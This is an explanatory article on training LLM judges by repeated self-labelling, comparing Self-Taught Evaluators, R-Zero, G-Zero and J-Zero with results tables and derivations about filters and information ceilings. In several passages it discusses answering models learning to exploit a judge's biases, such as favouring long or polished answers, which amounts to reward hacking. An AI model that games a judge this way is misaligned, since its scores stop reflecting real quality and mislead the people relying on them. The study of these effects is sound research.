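# Self-trained LLM judges: do repeated rounds of self-labelling keep improving them, and when should they stop?

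## How a language-model judge trains its own successor

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates answers to a question. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first systematic studies of such judges. In its pairwise format, the judge compares two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer on its own. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with human preferences in more than 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other. An older kind of judge, the scalar reward model, outputs only a number for an answer, without giving reasons.

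Developers use judges both to evaluate models and to train them. Many public leaderboards rank chat models by the verdicts of one fixed judge. In training, the judge's verdicts serve as the reward. The model writes several answers, the judge picks the better ones, and an algorithm adjusts the model to write more like them. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) also describes using a judge after training to choose among several candidate answers before the user sees any. A model trained on a judge's verdicts also picks up the judge's faults. For example, if the judge favours long answers, the model will tend to write long answers.

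The usual way to train a judge is to pay people to compare answers and fit the judge to their verdicts. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) argues that these human labels are expensive, particularly in coding and mathematics, where only experts can say which answer is better. It adds that the labels become outdated because they compare answers from older models, while newer models write better answers with different mistakes. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same case for judges of vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

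Self-training is a way to avoid both problems. A first model, the seed judge, helps to label new pairs of answers, and a successor learns from the labelled pairs. The successor then takes over as judge, and the cycle, called a round, repeats. Researchers who have run these loops report different results. Some judges improve for several rounds, some stop improving near a level that the seed judge seems to set, and some get worse. Differences in procedure, especially in where the labels come from, explain much of the disagreement.

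### Accuracy and position bias

The basic measure of a judge is its accuracy on human-labelled response pairs, which is how often it agrees with people about which of two answers to the same instruction is better. Guessing scores 50%. Researchers partly choose what counts as the human verdict. For HelpSteer2, a dataset that Wang and colleagues use as a test, people scored each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and the researchers treated the answer with the higher summed score as the better one.

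Accuracy can hide what Zheng and colleagues call position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. They measured it by generating two similar answers to each question with GPT-3.5 and asking several judges to compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and preferred whichever answer came first in 30%. Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, was consistent in only 23.8%. The test was hard, since people might not have been able to tell some of these answers apart, and the models are long obsolete. Position bias is still a problem, though. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a comparison of remedies for judge bias, still lists swapping the answers' positions as the most common remedy. The bias can also favour the last answer. The last judge that Wang and colleagues trained scored 85.5% on RewardBench, a standard set of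 about 3,000 test pairs, when the better answer always came first, and 91.1% when it always came last.

The swapped-order check runs the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and accepts its verdict only if it picks the same answer both times. Position-consistent accuracy applies this check to the score, counting a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. A judge that picks at random gets 25%, and one that always picks the first answer gets zero, although both would score about 50% on ordinary accuracy. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the open model from Meta that Wang and colleagues used as their seed, had an ordinary accuracy of 65.5% on HelpSteer2 and a position-consistent accuracy of 56.5%. The gap implies that its verdict changed with the order on about 18% of the pairs.

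### One round, step by step

The loop of Wang and colleagues is simple enough to follow in full.

1. *Gather instructions.* The team started from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. A language model sorted the requests by type, and the team kept 20,582 that called for reasoning.
2. *Produce response pairs.* A model answered each instruction. It then wrote a related but different instruction and answered that one as well as it could.
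3. *Obtain labels.* The second answer is a good answer to the wrong question, so the first gets the label "better". Nobody has to compare the two.
4. *Sample written judgments.* The current judge considers each pair 15 times. Each time it writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict, A or B. The sampling involves some randomness, so the 15 judgments differ.
5. *Filter.* The team discards every judgment whose verdict contradicts the label, then keeps one of the remaining judgments at random. If none remains, the pair drops out.
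6. *Fine-tune.* The successor trains on the surviving pairs, with the pair as input and the kept judgment as the text to reproduce.

The successor then returns to step 4 as the judge. Let $x$ be the instruction, $y_A$ and $y_B$ the two answers, $r$ the written reasoning and $c$ the verdict. Fine-tuning minimises $-\log P(r, c \mid x, y_A, y_B)$, summed over the kept judgments, which are those from the predecessor that reached the expected verdict.

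The first round was a partial exception. Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, had written the answers and also supplied that round's judgments. The Llama-based judge made the judgments only from the second round on, so a loop called "self-taught" may still rely partly on another model at the start.

The pool for a round is the set of instructions and response pairs that go through that round, and the retention rate is the share of the pool that remains after step 5.

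### Where the labels come from

Self-training systems differ most in step 3. In the simplest version, the label is the current judge's own verdict, called a self-label, or a pseudo-label in older literature. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the judge outputs a probability for each answer in an unlabelled pair, and the threshold for keeping the pair is 0.8. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.87, the pair is labelled "A is better" and enters the training set, but at 0.6 it is left out. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the self-labels come from scores. The model writes four answers to a prompt and scores each out of five, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become the better and worse halves of a pair.

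A label by construction comes from how the pair of answers was made. Wang and colleagues' off-target answers are one case. Lin and colleagues introduce errors more directly, by having their model describe a picture and then rewrite a description with deliberate mistakes. In their example, the original describes a city skyline with a bustling downtown and glass towers of 40 to 50 storeys, while the altered version describes a quiet suburb with colonial brick buildings of 10 to 15 storeys. The original is labelled "better" because it should contain fewer mistakes than the altered version, though it may still contain some.

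For questions with a short, definite answer, Lin and colleagues rely on agreement among samples. The model answers the same question 16 times. If nine of the answers are "12" and the rest vary, they label "12" as the better answer and a randomly chosen different answer as the worse. They use a question only if at least five answers match. The most common answer can still be wrong, and if the model makes the same mistake consistently, the labels will contain it.

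These sources of labels differ in how much they depend on the judge being trained. A self-label depends on it entirely. Agreement among samples is only slightly more independent, since it draws on the underlying model's answers rather than the judge's verdicts. A label by construction doesn't depend on the current judge's view of the pair, so it is an anchor, a source of labels or checks outside the judge's verdicts. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks the signals that self-improving systems use, with formal proof checkers at the top, learned judges well below them, and a model's own confidence and self-consistency at the bottom. Labels by construction have no obvious place in this ranking, because their quality depends on how well the spoiling worked.

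A stronger model can also supply the labels. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), smaller judges learn from the verdicts and reasoning of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. This is distillation rather than self-training, because the teacher stays fixed and the student never replaces it.

### What the filter lets through

A filter that discards every wrong verdict sounds strict. With 15 attempts per pair it is quite lenient. Suppose the judge gives the right verdict on a certain pair with probability $p$ each time, independently. The pair drops out only if all 15 judgments are wrong, so it survives with probability

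$$1 - (1 - p)^{15}.$$

A pair on which the judge is right 20% of the time survives with probability $1 - 0.8^{15}$, or about 96%. The probability is still about 54% if the judge is right 5% of the time, and falls to about 14% at 1%. The rule would keep almost all of a pool consisting only of pairs that the judge gets wrong 80% of the time, so a high retention rate is weak evidence that the judge is any good.

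Keeping only one correct judgment from each surviving pair also tilts the training set towards hard pairs, where the judge has more to learn. A pair the judge gets right 20% of the time counts as much as one it gets right 99% of the time. If the team had kept every correct judgment, the hard pair would have contributed about three examples and the easy one about 15. Wang and colleagues expected the set to grow as the judge improved and found more correct judgments, which would give it "a kind of automatic curriculum". By the formula, nearly all of that growth has to come from pairs the judge had almost always got wrong, because almost every pair above 20% is already in the set.

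This leniency lets through both lucky guesses and wrong labels. With only two possible verdicts, a judge that guesses blindly will pick the right one at least once in 15 tries in all but about one case in 33,000. Chen and colleagues point to the same weakness in reasoning research, where selecting by the final answer admits lucky guesses based on wrong reasoning. If the spoiled answer is in fact the better one, and the judge recognizes this 80% of the time, there is still a 96% chance that at least one of its 15 judgments endorses the wrong label, and the successor will learn from that judgment.

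In a training example that Wang and colleagues print, a user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both answers reach 35% by the same calculation. The judge gives both full marks for accuracy, relevance, clarity and use of the formula, then prefers answer A because it uses the term "percentage difference". If the label was meant to separate a good answer from a bad one, it failed here, and the successor is trained on a difference in wording instead.

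Lin and colleagues use a stricter filter, which keeps a pair only if the judge's verdict matches the label in both orders. With one judgment per order and the same $p$ in each, a pair with $p$ = 20% would survive 4% of the time and a pair with $p$ = 90% would survive 81% of the time. No pair would survive if the judge always chose the first answer. The filter removes most lucky guesses and much of the position bias, but also most of the hard pairs. Lin and colleagues report that their retention rate rose from 19% at the start to 43% by the fourth round. Under this filter, the rise means that the judge agreed with the labels more often, but it doesn't show that the labels are right.

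Self-labels need a different kind of filter, because each label is the judge's own usual verdict. He et al. keep only the confident labels, noting that training on all of them would leave the model where it started.

### Choices that differ between systems

Besides the labels, designers have to decide whether each round uses a fresh pool, which model it starts from, and how to train that model.

| System | Labels | Pool | Each round starts from | Training |
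|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Self-labels | New prompts each round | The last model | Preference optimisation |
| Wang and colleagues | By construction | Pairs built before the rounds | The seed | Fine-tuning on written judgments |
| He and colleagues | Self-labels, usually plus some human labels | Same pool each round | The last judge | Fine-tuning on verdicts alone |
| Lin and colleagues | By construction, and agreement among samples | New pairs each round | The last judge | Fine-tuning on written judgments |

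Reusing a pool avoids generating new comparisons, and a better judge can correct labels that its predecessor got wrong. A fresh pool has to be generated, but it adds comparisons that no earlier judge has seen. Restarting from the seed each round passes on only the kept judgments, while continuing from the last judge also passes on its weights, including any faults learned in earlier rounds.

The third choice has changed most since 2024. Fine-tuning on written judgments gives the model good examples to imitate, while reinforcement learning has the model write judgments and adjusts it according to the reward they earn. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 22,000 response pairs with known labels and gave a judgment a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise. It gave a further reward only when the verdict was right with the two responses in either order, which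 builds the swapped-order check into training. An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, had learned from the same pairs in two rounds of preference optimisation, a method that trains on preferred and rejected outputs, so the two can be compared directly. With 70-billion-parameter models, both built on Llama models from 2024, J1 scored 69.6 against EvalPlanner's 67.9 on PPE, a large benchmark, but 93.3 against 93.8 on RewardBench.

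The two methods are closer than they look. If the reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the basic update in reinforcement learning follows

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{c}_i = c_i)\,\nabla \log P(\hat{r}_i, \hat{c}_i \mid x_i, y_{A,i}, y_{B,i})\right],$$

where $c_i$ is the label of pair $i$ and the hats mark what the judge wrote. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is zero for every wrong verdict, so wrong judgments contribute nothing, just as if a filter had thrown them out. The weighting differs, however. Here a pair that the judge gets right 20% of the time contributes on only a fifth of the attempts, while the keep-one-of-15 rule lets it in 96% of the time.

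By September 2026, according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), reinforcement learning on the final verdict had become the dominant way to train pairwise judges. Reinforcement learning can also make each round of self-training extremely short. In *RecurSE* (2026), a copy of the current judge audits the reasoning in the judge's evaluations, and the copy's score is the reward, which includes no outside labels. The copy updates in step with the judge, so the successor takes over the auditing without a separate stage of labelling and retraining.

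### Where the idea comes from

The oldest precursor is pseudo-labelling, which machine-learning researchers used long before chatbots. A classifier labels unlabelled data, keeps the labels it is most confident about, and trains on them. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied a related loop to language-model reasoning. Their model wrote out its reasoning for questions with known answers, and they fine-tuned on the reasoning that reached the right answer, repeating this until performance levelled off. They restarted from the original model each time to avoid overfitting, as Wang and colleagues later did. They also noticed that the loop stalls once the model solves no new problems, because it learns nothing from questions it always fails. For those questions, they showed the model the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it.

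In 2024 Yuan and colleagues stopped using known answers and had one model both write responses and score them, arguing that a frozen reward model limits the model trained on it. They expected the gains to saturate eventually. Meta-rewarding, a successor method described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), added a third role in which the model grades its own grading, so that the judge would improve along with the writer. *Self-Taught Evaluators* followed the same year and trained only the judge. The field has since grown quickly. Chen and colleagues place 318 of their 1,250 papers under self-evaluation, 82% of them posted in 2026. They also consider it an open question whether a checker that trains itself escapes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

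## The case that repeated rounds keep improving the judge

A judge can improve by training on its own judgments if something other than the judge decides which ones to keep. In Wang and colleagues' loop, the way each pair is constructed determines its label, and the judge supplies only the reasoning. The judge's mistakes reduce the amount of training material in a round but don't change the labels. A better judge produces more and better material, so each round should train a stronger judge.

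The amount of material has little room to grow, since 15 attempts already let almost every pair through the filter. The quality has more. Suppose that the judge works out the right verdict in a share $k$ of its attempts at a pair and guesses in the rest. Half of the guesses are right, so among the judgments that survive the filter, the share with real reasoning behind them is

$$\frac{k}{k + (1-k)/2} = \frac{2k}{1+k}.$$

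A third of the surviving judgments are lucky guesses at $k = 0.5$, but only a ninth are at $k = 0.8$, so the stronger judge's successor imitates much sounder reasoning.

This argument assumes that the labels are mostly right and that the pool still holds pairs the judge can learn from. A judge that already reasons well about every pair in a fixed pool gains nothing from another pass. On this view, further improvement requires making harder pairs. Wang and colleagues ran their loop on a fixed pool, while J-Zero, a 2026 system, makes new and harder pairs every round.

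### Five rounds on a fixed pool

In 2024, Wang and colleagues at Meta ran their self-labelling loop for five rounds, starting from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. That model is now obsolete, so whether the scores rose or fell matters more than how high they were.

| Round | RewardBench | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | MT-Bench | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 65.5 |
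| 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 | 79.0 | 68.4 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 97.5 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 | 78.9 | 70.8 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 77.5 | 71.4 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 78.9 | 71.0 |

RewardBench's four categories are Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The MT-Bench column shows agreement with human verdicts, excluding ties, and the HelpSteer2 column shows accuracy averaged over both answer orders.

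The judge's RewardBench score rose in every round, by 12.9 points in total. The first round added 8.5 points, about two thirds of the gain, and the later rounds added 2.1, 1.5, 0.2 and 0.6. The last two gains are too small to mean much on their own, because the fifth-round judge's score ranged from 88.3 to 88.9 when the team shuffled the order of the answers in five different ways.

On two of the three tests, the judge kept improving for two or three rounds after the first. Its accuracy on HelpSteer2 rose 2.9 points in the first round and another 3.0 by the fourth, then fell by 0.4. Its position-consistent accuracy also peaked in the fourth round, at 61.9%. On MT-Bench, the third test, it gained 1.2 points in the first round and nothing afterwards, which left it about level with GPT-4 at 79.1. Scores for individual MT-Bench categories are noisy. For example, agreement on mathematics questions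 fell to 73.3% in the fourth round and was back at 82.5% in the fifth.

The later gains on RewardBench were also narrow. Between the first and fifth rounds, Chat Hard rose by 15.2 points. The overall score for the trained judges is the plain average of the four categories, so this rise accounts for 3.8 of the 4.4 points gained overall. Safety rose by 5.8 points, while Chat and Reasoning fell by 1.7 and 1.6. The fall in Reasoning is odd because the judge trained on requests chosen for requiring reasoning.

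One-round experiments with other data suggest that much of what the judge learns depends on the pool of requests used. Training on pairs built from coding requests, mathematics problems or safety conversations left the Chat Hard score slightly below the seed's 58.9. Only the reasoning requests raised it, to 70.6. The method of producing the worse answer also mattered. One round reached 83.8 on RewardBench with the off-target answers, but only 80.7 when the team asked a model for a bad answer to the original instruction.

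The final score was strong for 2024. It was above GPT-4's 84.3 and level with Gemini 1.5 Pro's 88.1, while a parallel run on human-labelled pairs reached 87.0. But Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the next release of the seed model, scored 82.2 with no judge training. Its improvement over the seed model was more than half as large as the gain from five rounds of self-training.

### What the first round owed to Mixtral

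The largest gain is also the weakest evidence for self-training, because the judgments behind it came from Mixtral. The paper words this loosely, saying that Mixtral supplied the judgments for training "$M_0$", which elsewhere is the name of the untrained seed. But the first round almost certainly used Mixtral's judgments, because a Llama model trained on Mixtral's judgments of Mixtral's answers in the appendix scored 83.9, with exactly the same four category scores as the published first round.

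The comparison also shows that outside help increased the first-round gain, which was 8.5 points with that help. When Llama judged Mixtral's answers, the trained model scored 80.0, a gain of 4.6 points. When Llama both wrote and judged the answers, it scored 81.4, a gain of 6.0. Wang and colleagues report only one round for each variant, so we don't know whether an all-Llama run would have caught up later.

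The paper is also inconsistent about whether the response pairs changed between rounds. According to one sentence, the previous round's judge generates new preferences each time, but according to the description of the data, Mixtral wrote both answers, and there is no mention of rewriting them. If the pairs stayed fixed, the later rounds improved the judgments without adding any comparisons, which would help explain why the gains shrank.

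The period from the second round to the fifth is a cleaner test of whether repeated rounds keep improving the judge, because the Llama judge was then producing its own training material. Over those rounds it gained 4.4 points on RewardBench and 2.6 on HelpSteer2, but did not improve on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues note that the method needs a seed model that already gives reasonable evaluations, and they did not try it on small models.

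### Loops that write their own tasks

Other researchers have the model write new tasks each round, aimed at whatever it can't yet do. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, made two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each question ten times. The Solver's most common answer serves as the label. If a share $\hat{p}$ of the answers agrees with it, the Challenger earns

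$$1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

less a penalty for repeating itself. It does best with questions on which about half of the answers agree. The Solver then trains on the questions where between three and seven of its ten answers match.

With Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, the average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 48.1 after one round and 49.1 after three, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. The majority answers used as labels became less reliable as the questions grew harder. Taking GPT-4o's answers as correct, Huang and colleagues found that 79% of the labels were right in the first round and 63% in the third. A single model playing both roles did worse than two separate copies. Its score peaked in the first round, and its labels were less accurate throughout.

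Wrong labels can't fully explain the decline. In a separate check with Gemini as the reference, a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse when 71% of its labels were still right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were right. The team suspects that a model training only on its own output also loses variety or exaggerates its biases.

R-Zero has no judge, and majority voting works only for questions with a definite answer. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, extended the approach to open-ended requests, again without a judge. In their view, a model that trains on a judge's scores cannot surpass the judge's ability, and it learns to exploit the judge's liking for certain styles. In G-Zero, one model writes a request and a hint, and another answers the request both with and without the hint. The hinted answer gets the label "better", which makes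 this a label by construction. The hint-writer's reward is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\right],$$

less penalties for long hints and repeated requests. Here $\pi$ is the answering model, $q$ the request, $h$ the hint, and $a_1, \dots, a_T$ the words or word fragments of the unhinted answer. A large $\delta$ means that, once the model sees the hint, its original answer looks unlikely to it.

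Huang and colleagues ran G-Zero for two rounds. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the average over seven measures rose from 33.95 to 34.96 after the first round and 35.43 after the second. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it rose from 42.77 to 43.08 and then 43.90. They also prove that, in an idealized version with varied enough data, at least one round produces a model close to the best achievable, and that the gap grows with the share of wrong labels. The proof doesn't identify which round produces that model, so it doesn't guarantee that the last round is the best.

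### How J-Zero trains its judge

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Korean university KAIST, reintroduced the judge and trained it along with the Challenger and Solver. The Challenger and Solver started from the same base model. The judge started as an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model from the Skywork series, which other researchers had already trained on preference data curated partly by people. The "zero data" in the paper's title therefore describes only the training loop.

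In each round, the Challenger trains first. The judge scores the Solver's answers to each task between 0 and 1, and the Challenger's reward is 1 minus the average score, less a penalty for repetition, so it learns to write tasks that the Solver handles badly. The Solver then trains to raise its scores, using the tasks on which they vary most, because it can learn from the difference between its usual answers and its occasional much better ones.

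The judge trains last, continuing from its weights of the previous round. For a task $x$ with a better answer $y^+$ and a worse answer $y^-$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(J(x, y^+) - J(x, y^-)\right),$$

where $J$ is the judge's raw score and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the judge scores the better answer well above the worse one.

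All of the labels come from how the pairs are built. For half of the pairs, the Challenger and the Solver both answer a task the Challenger wrote, and the Solver's answer is labelled "better" because the Solver has been trained to answer well, while the Challenger has been trained only to ask hard questions.

For the other half, the Challenger splits a task into three to five parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the answers. A request to plan a family's week in Paris, for example, becomes separate questions about transport, hotels, activities, restaurants and the layout of the itinerary. The combined answer is labelled better than the one the Solver writes in one go. The technique comes from iterated amplification, a 2018 proposal by Christiano and colleagues for improving a weak model's work by breaking up hard problems. Chu and colleagues use it to show the judge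 better answers than the Solver can yet write directly, so that the judge can recognize such answers when the Solver starts to produce them.

Neither kind of label uses the judge's own verdict, but the Solver-over-Challenger labels still depend on the judge indirectly. The Solver has trained to score well with this judge, so any fault in the judge, such as favouring long answers, is likely to show up in the Solver's answers. Labelling those answers as better will reinforce the fault. This is less of a problem for the combined answers, because the Solver wrote the material on both sides of the comparison.

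### Ten rounds of gains in the answering model

Chu and colleagues mainly report results for the Solver, not the judge. They tested the Solver on 11 benchmarks with checkable answers, covering mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following, and on three open-ended chat and writing benchmarks graded by other language models. The scores below are for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| System | Checkable answers | Open-ended |
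|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero, frozen 8B judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero, trained 8B judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| J-Zero, frozen 3B judge | 52.1 | 19.6 |
| J-Zero, trained 3B judge | 52.6 | 22.3 |

With the trained 8B judge, both averages rose in every round through the tenth, when the training budget ran out. When Chu and colleagues reran R-Zero and G-Zero, both peaked in the second round. R-Zero's peak evidently depends on the set-up, since its developers saw the 4-billion-parameter model improve for three rounds. Chu and colleagues chose each method's final round using the benchmark averages they report, which somewhat inflates the results for all the methods.

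The gains carried over to Qwen3-8B-Base, which rose from 50.7 to 58.6 on the checkable benchmarks and from 13.2 to 23.4 on the open-ended ones. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 1.9 and 0.35 points. Unlike the Qwen base models, it had already learned to follow instructions before the loop began. Some of the large gains on Qwen may therefore come from learning to answer like a chat assistant, which can happen only once. The smaller Qwen model's rise from 6.2 to 28.6 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, is consistent with this.

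Chu and colleagues ran the loop with the judge frozen to measure how much the judge's training contributed. This version kept up with the full system for three rounds, then levelled off. It ended 1.7 points lower than the full system on the checkable benchmarks and 4.4 lower on the open-ended ones, which is good evidence that training the judge prolongs the gains. But most of the improvement doesn't depend on that training, since the Solver with a frozen judge still made about four fifths of the full gain on the checkable benchmarks and three fifths on the open-ended ones. The frozen-judge version also beat R-Zero and G-Zero on both, so much of J-Zero's lead over them comes from starting with a good reward model, which they lack.

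Chu and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to a ceiling set by the frozen judge. Once the Solver's answers are as good as any the judge can tell apart, the judge's scores stop carrying information. One of them wrote in a comment posted with *J-Zero* (2026) in August, "Frozen Judge set the upper bound of self-evolving LLMs." Their experiment with a smaller judge from the same Skywork series fits this explanation poorly. The Solver reached 19.6 on the open-ended benchmarks with the frozen 3-billion-parameter judge and 16.4 with the frozen 8-billion-parameter one. If a judge's ability set the limit, the Solver should have stopped lower with the smaller judge, unless that judge was better at this task.

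Another possible explanation is that the Solver gradually learns to exploit a frozen judge's fixed weaknesses, whereas retraining keeps changing those weaknesses. Retraining would then make the gains last longer even if the judge barely improved overall. Training the judge raised the average of the two columns by 3.1 points with the larger judge and 1.7 with the smaller.

### Checking the labels

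Chu and colleagues also tested the assumptions behind their labels. In every round, they showed the judge's training pairs to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic, and asked it which answer in each pair was better. They presented each pair in both orders and left out ties.

Claude preferred the Solver's answer to the Challenger's in 87.9% of cases in the first round, but this later fell to about 66%. Chu and colleagues attribute the fall to the tasks, which grew so hard that both models answered them badly and the difference between the answers shrank. Splitting up a task helps only when the Solver can handle the parts. In the first round, Claude preferred the combined answer to the Solver's direct answer only 21.1% of the time, so by Claude's judgment nearly four in five of the labels favouring the combined answer were wrong. That share stayed below 50% for three rounds,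 passed it in the fourth and later reached 70 to 80%.

Chu and colleagues conclude that the judge always has one usable source of labels. But the two kinds of pair have equal weight in training, so in the first round Claude agreed with only about 55% of the labels overall, barely better than chance. By the later rounds it agreed with around 70%. The timing fits the frozen-judge experiment, where the two versions stayed close for three rounds and separated at about the point where the combined answers began to win. Leaving out the combined answers also lowered the overall average by 1.6 points, compared with 1.0 for leaving out the Solver-over-Challenger pairs.

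The audit is limited because Claude is itself an LLM judge and no people checked the pairs. Claude was also told not to declare a tie, so the ties the team left out were presumably pairs on which its verdict changed when their order was swapped. Those are likely to be the closest comparisons, and counting them would bring every figure nearer to 50%.

### How much the judge itself improved

The Solver's gains over ten rounds don't show that the judge also improved each round, but Chu and colleagues tested the judge separately on RM-Bench, a public benchmark for reward models that is unrelated to J-Zero's own pairs. The judge's average accuracy rose in every round, from 92.61% to 93.95%, which removed about 18% of its errors. That gain is small compared with the Solver's, whose open-ended score more than doubled, though a judge that starts above 92% has little room to improve.

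Nearly all of the change came from the Hard pairs in RM-Bench, which has three levels of difficulty based on how well the style of the answers indicates which is better. The better answer is the plainer one in Hard pairs and the more elaborate one in Easy pairs. Accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 85.08% to 89.85%, which removed about a third of the errors. Accuracy did not change on Normal pairs, the middle level, and fell from 97.40% to 96.66% on Easy pairs.

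This result counts against the worry that the Solver's tendencies would feed back into the judge, because a judge that had learned to favour elaborate answers should have done worse on the Hard pairs. The judge got no better at the Normal level, which suggests that it mainly became less biased towards polished answers. That is still useful in a judge that trains other models, because a Solver can easily exploit such a bias. Chu and colleagues make this argument too, and say they wanted a judge suited to the current Solver rather than a stronger judge in general. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points in chat, 1.2 in mathematics, 0.3 in code and 0.1 in safety.

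As of early October 2026, no independent team appears to have replicated J-Zero or published a critique of it. Two newer systems support the broader idea of changing the reward as the answering model changes. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) revises a written list of scoring criteria during training. Its final model averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, 9.5 points more than a model trained with a scalar reward model. When GPT-5.4 applied the criteria to RewardBench 2, they scored 65.7, against 63.4 for criteria from a competing method. *EvoRS* (2026) also changes its reward system during training. Three outside language models, judging without knowing which method had produced each text, each gave the final EvoRS model the top overall scores for writing and role-play.

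J-Zero's ten rounds also cover only one type of judge, the scalar reward model. Chu and colleagues leave to future work both Challengers and Solvers above 8 billion parameters and judges that write out their reasoning. For those judges, the closest comparison is still the five rounds run by Wang and colleagues, where most of the gain came in the first round.

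## The case that the seed judge sets the ceiling

The gains in Wang and colleagues' loop shrank once the judge was training on its own labels, as one would expect if self-training can only bring out abilities the seed judge already has.

The argument is simplest for a loop that uses only self-labels. The current judge produces every label from its own weights and the unlabelled pairs. Those weights came from the previous judge in the same way, and so on back to the seed. Calculation can only rearrange information, so however many rounds the developers run, the last judge holds no more information about which answers people prefer than the seed and the unlabelled pairs held together.

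The step about calculation is a theorem, the data-processing inequality. Let $Z$ stand for people's true preferences, $J_0$ for the seed and $J_t$ for the judge after $t$ rounds. If the unlabelled pairs reveal nothing about $Z$, then

$$I(Z; J_t) \le I(Z; J_0),$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing the judge reduces one's uncertainty about the preferences.

In practice the pairs do add information, because real conversations show what people ask for and answers from a stronger model show what good answers look like. The theorem also limits information, which is different from accuracy. A 200-digit number determines its prime factors, so a list of the factors contains no new information, but finding them can take enormous computation. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) resolve the puzzle this way in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describing self-improvement as extracting "hidden knowledge"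 that the model has but can't easily use.

### What a judge learns from its own verdicts

A short calculation shows where the gains can come from. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a judge with weights $\theta$ writes the judgment $y$ about the pair $x$. Fine-tuning on a judgment moves the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which makes that judgment more likely. If the judge trains on its own samples without any filter, the average direction is

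$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Training on a judgment makes it more likely and the others less likely, because the probabilities of all possible judgments add up to 1. When the judge samples each judgment exactly as often as its current probability implies, these changes cancel out. A small batch will still move the weights, but in no consistent direction. Longer training doesn't improve the judge either, because the successor that best fits the samples is an exact copy of the judge that produced them.

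Suppose the judge instead trains only on the verdict it considers more likely. Write its probability for "A is better" as $p = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is a raw score, positive when the judge prefers A, and $\sigma$ again squeezes it between 0 and 1. When $z$ is positive, the label is "A" and the derivative of the loss $-\log p$ with respect to $z$ is $-(1-p)$, so training raises $z$. Training likewise pushes a negative $z$ further below zero, because the label is then "B". A judge that was 70% sure might become 95% sure, but its verdict stays the same, and so does its accuracy on that pair.

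A filter can break the cancellation. If it gives each judgment a weight $w(y)$, the average direction becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \operatorname{Cov}\left(w(y),\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right),$$

because the second factor averages zero. All the consistent learning on a pair therefore comes from differences in how the filter treats the judgments. If the filter relies on an anchor, such as a label by construction, those differences can contain outside information. If it relies on the judge, they can't.

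A self-labelled loop can still gain from using extra computation to make the labels. Suppose a judge's verdicts vary from sample to sample, and that out of 100 pairs, it is right 70% of the time on 80 and 30% of the time on the other 20. A single sampled verdict is then right in 62% of cases. If the judge takes many samples per pair and trains on the majority verdict, its accuracy rises towards 80% but no further. This is an 18-point gain, but the seed judge could have reached about 80% from the start by majority vote.

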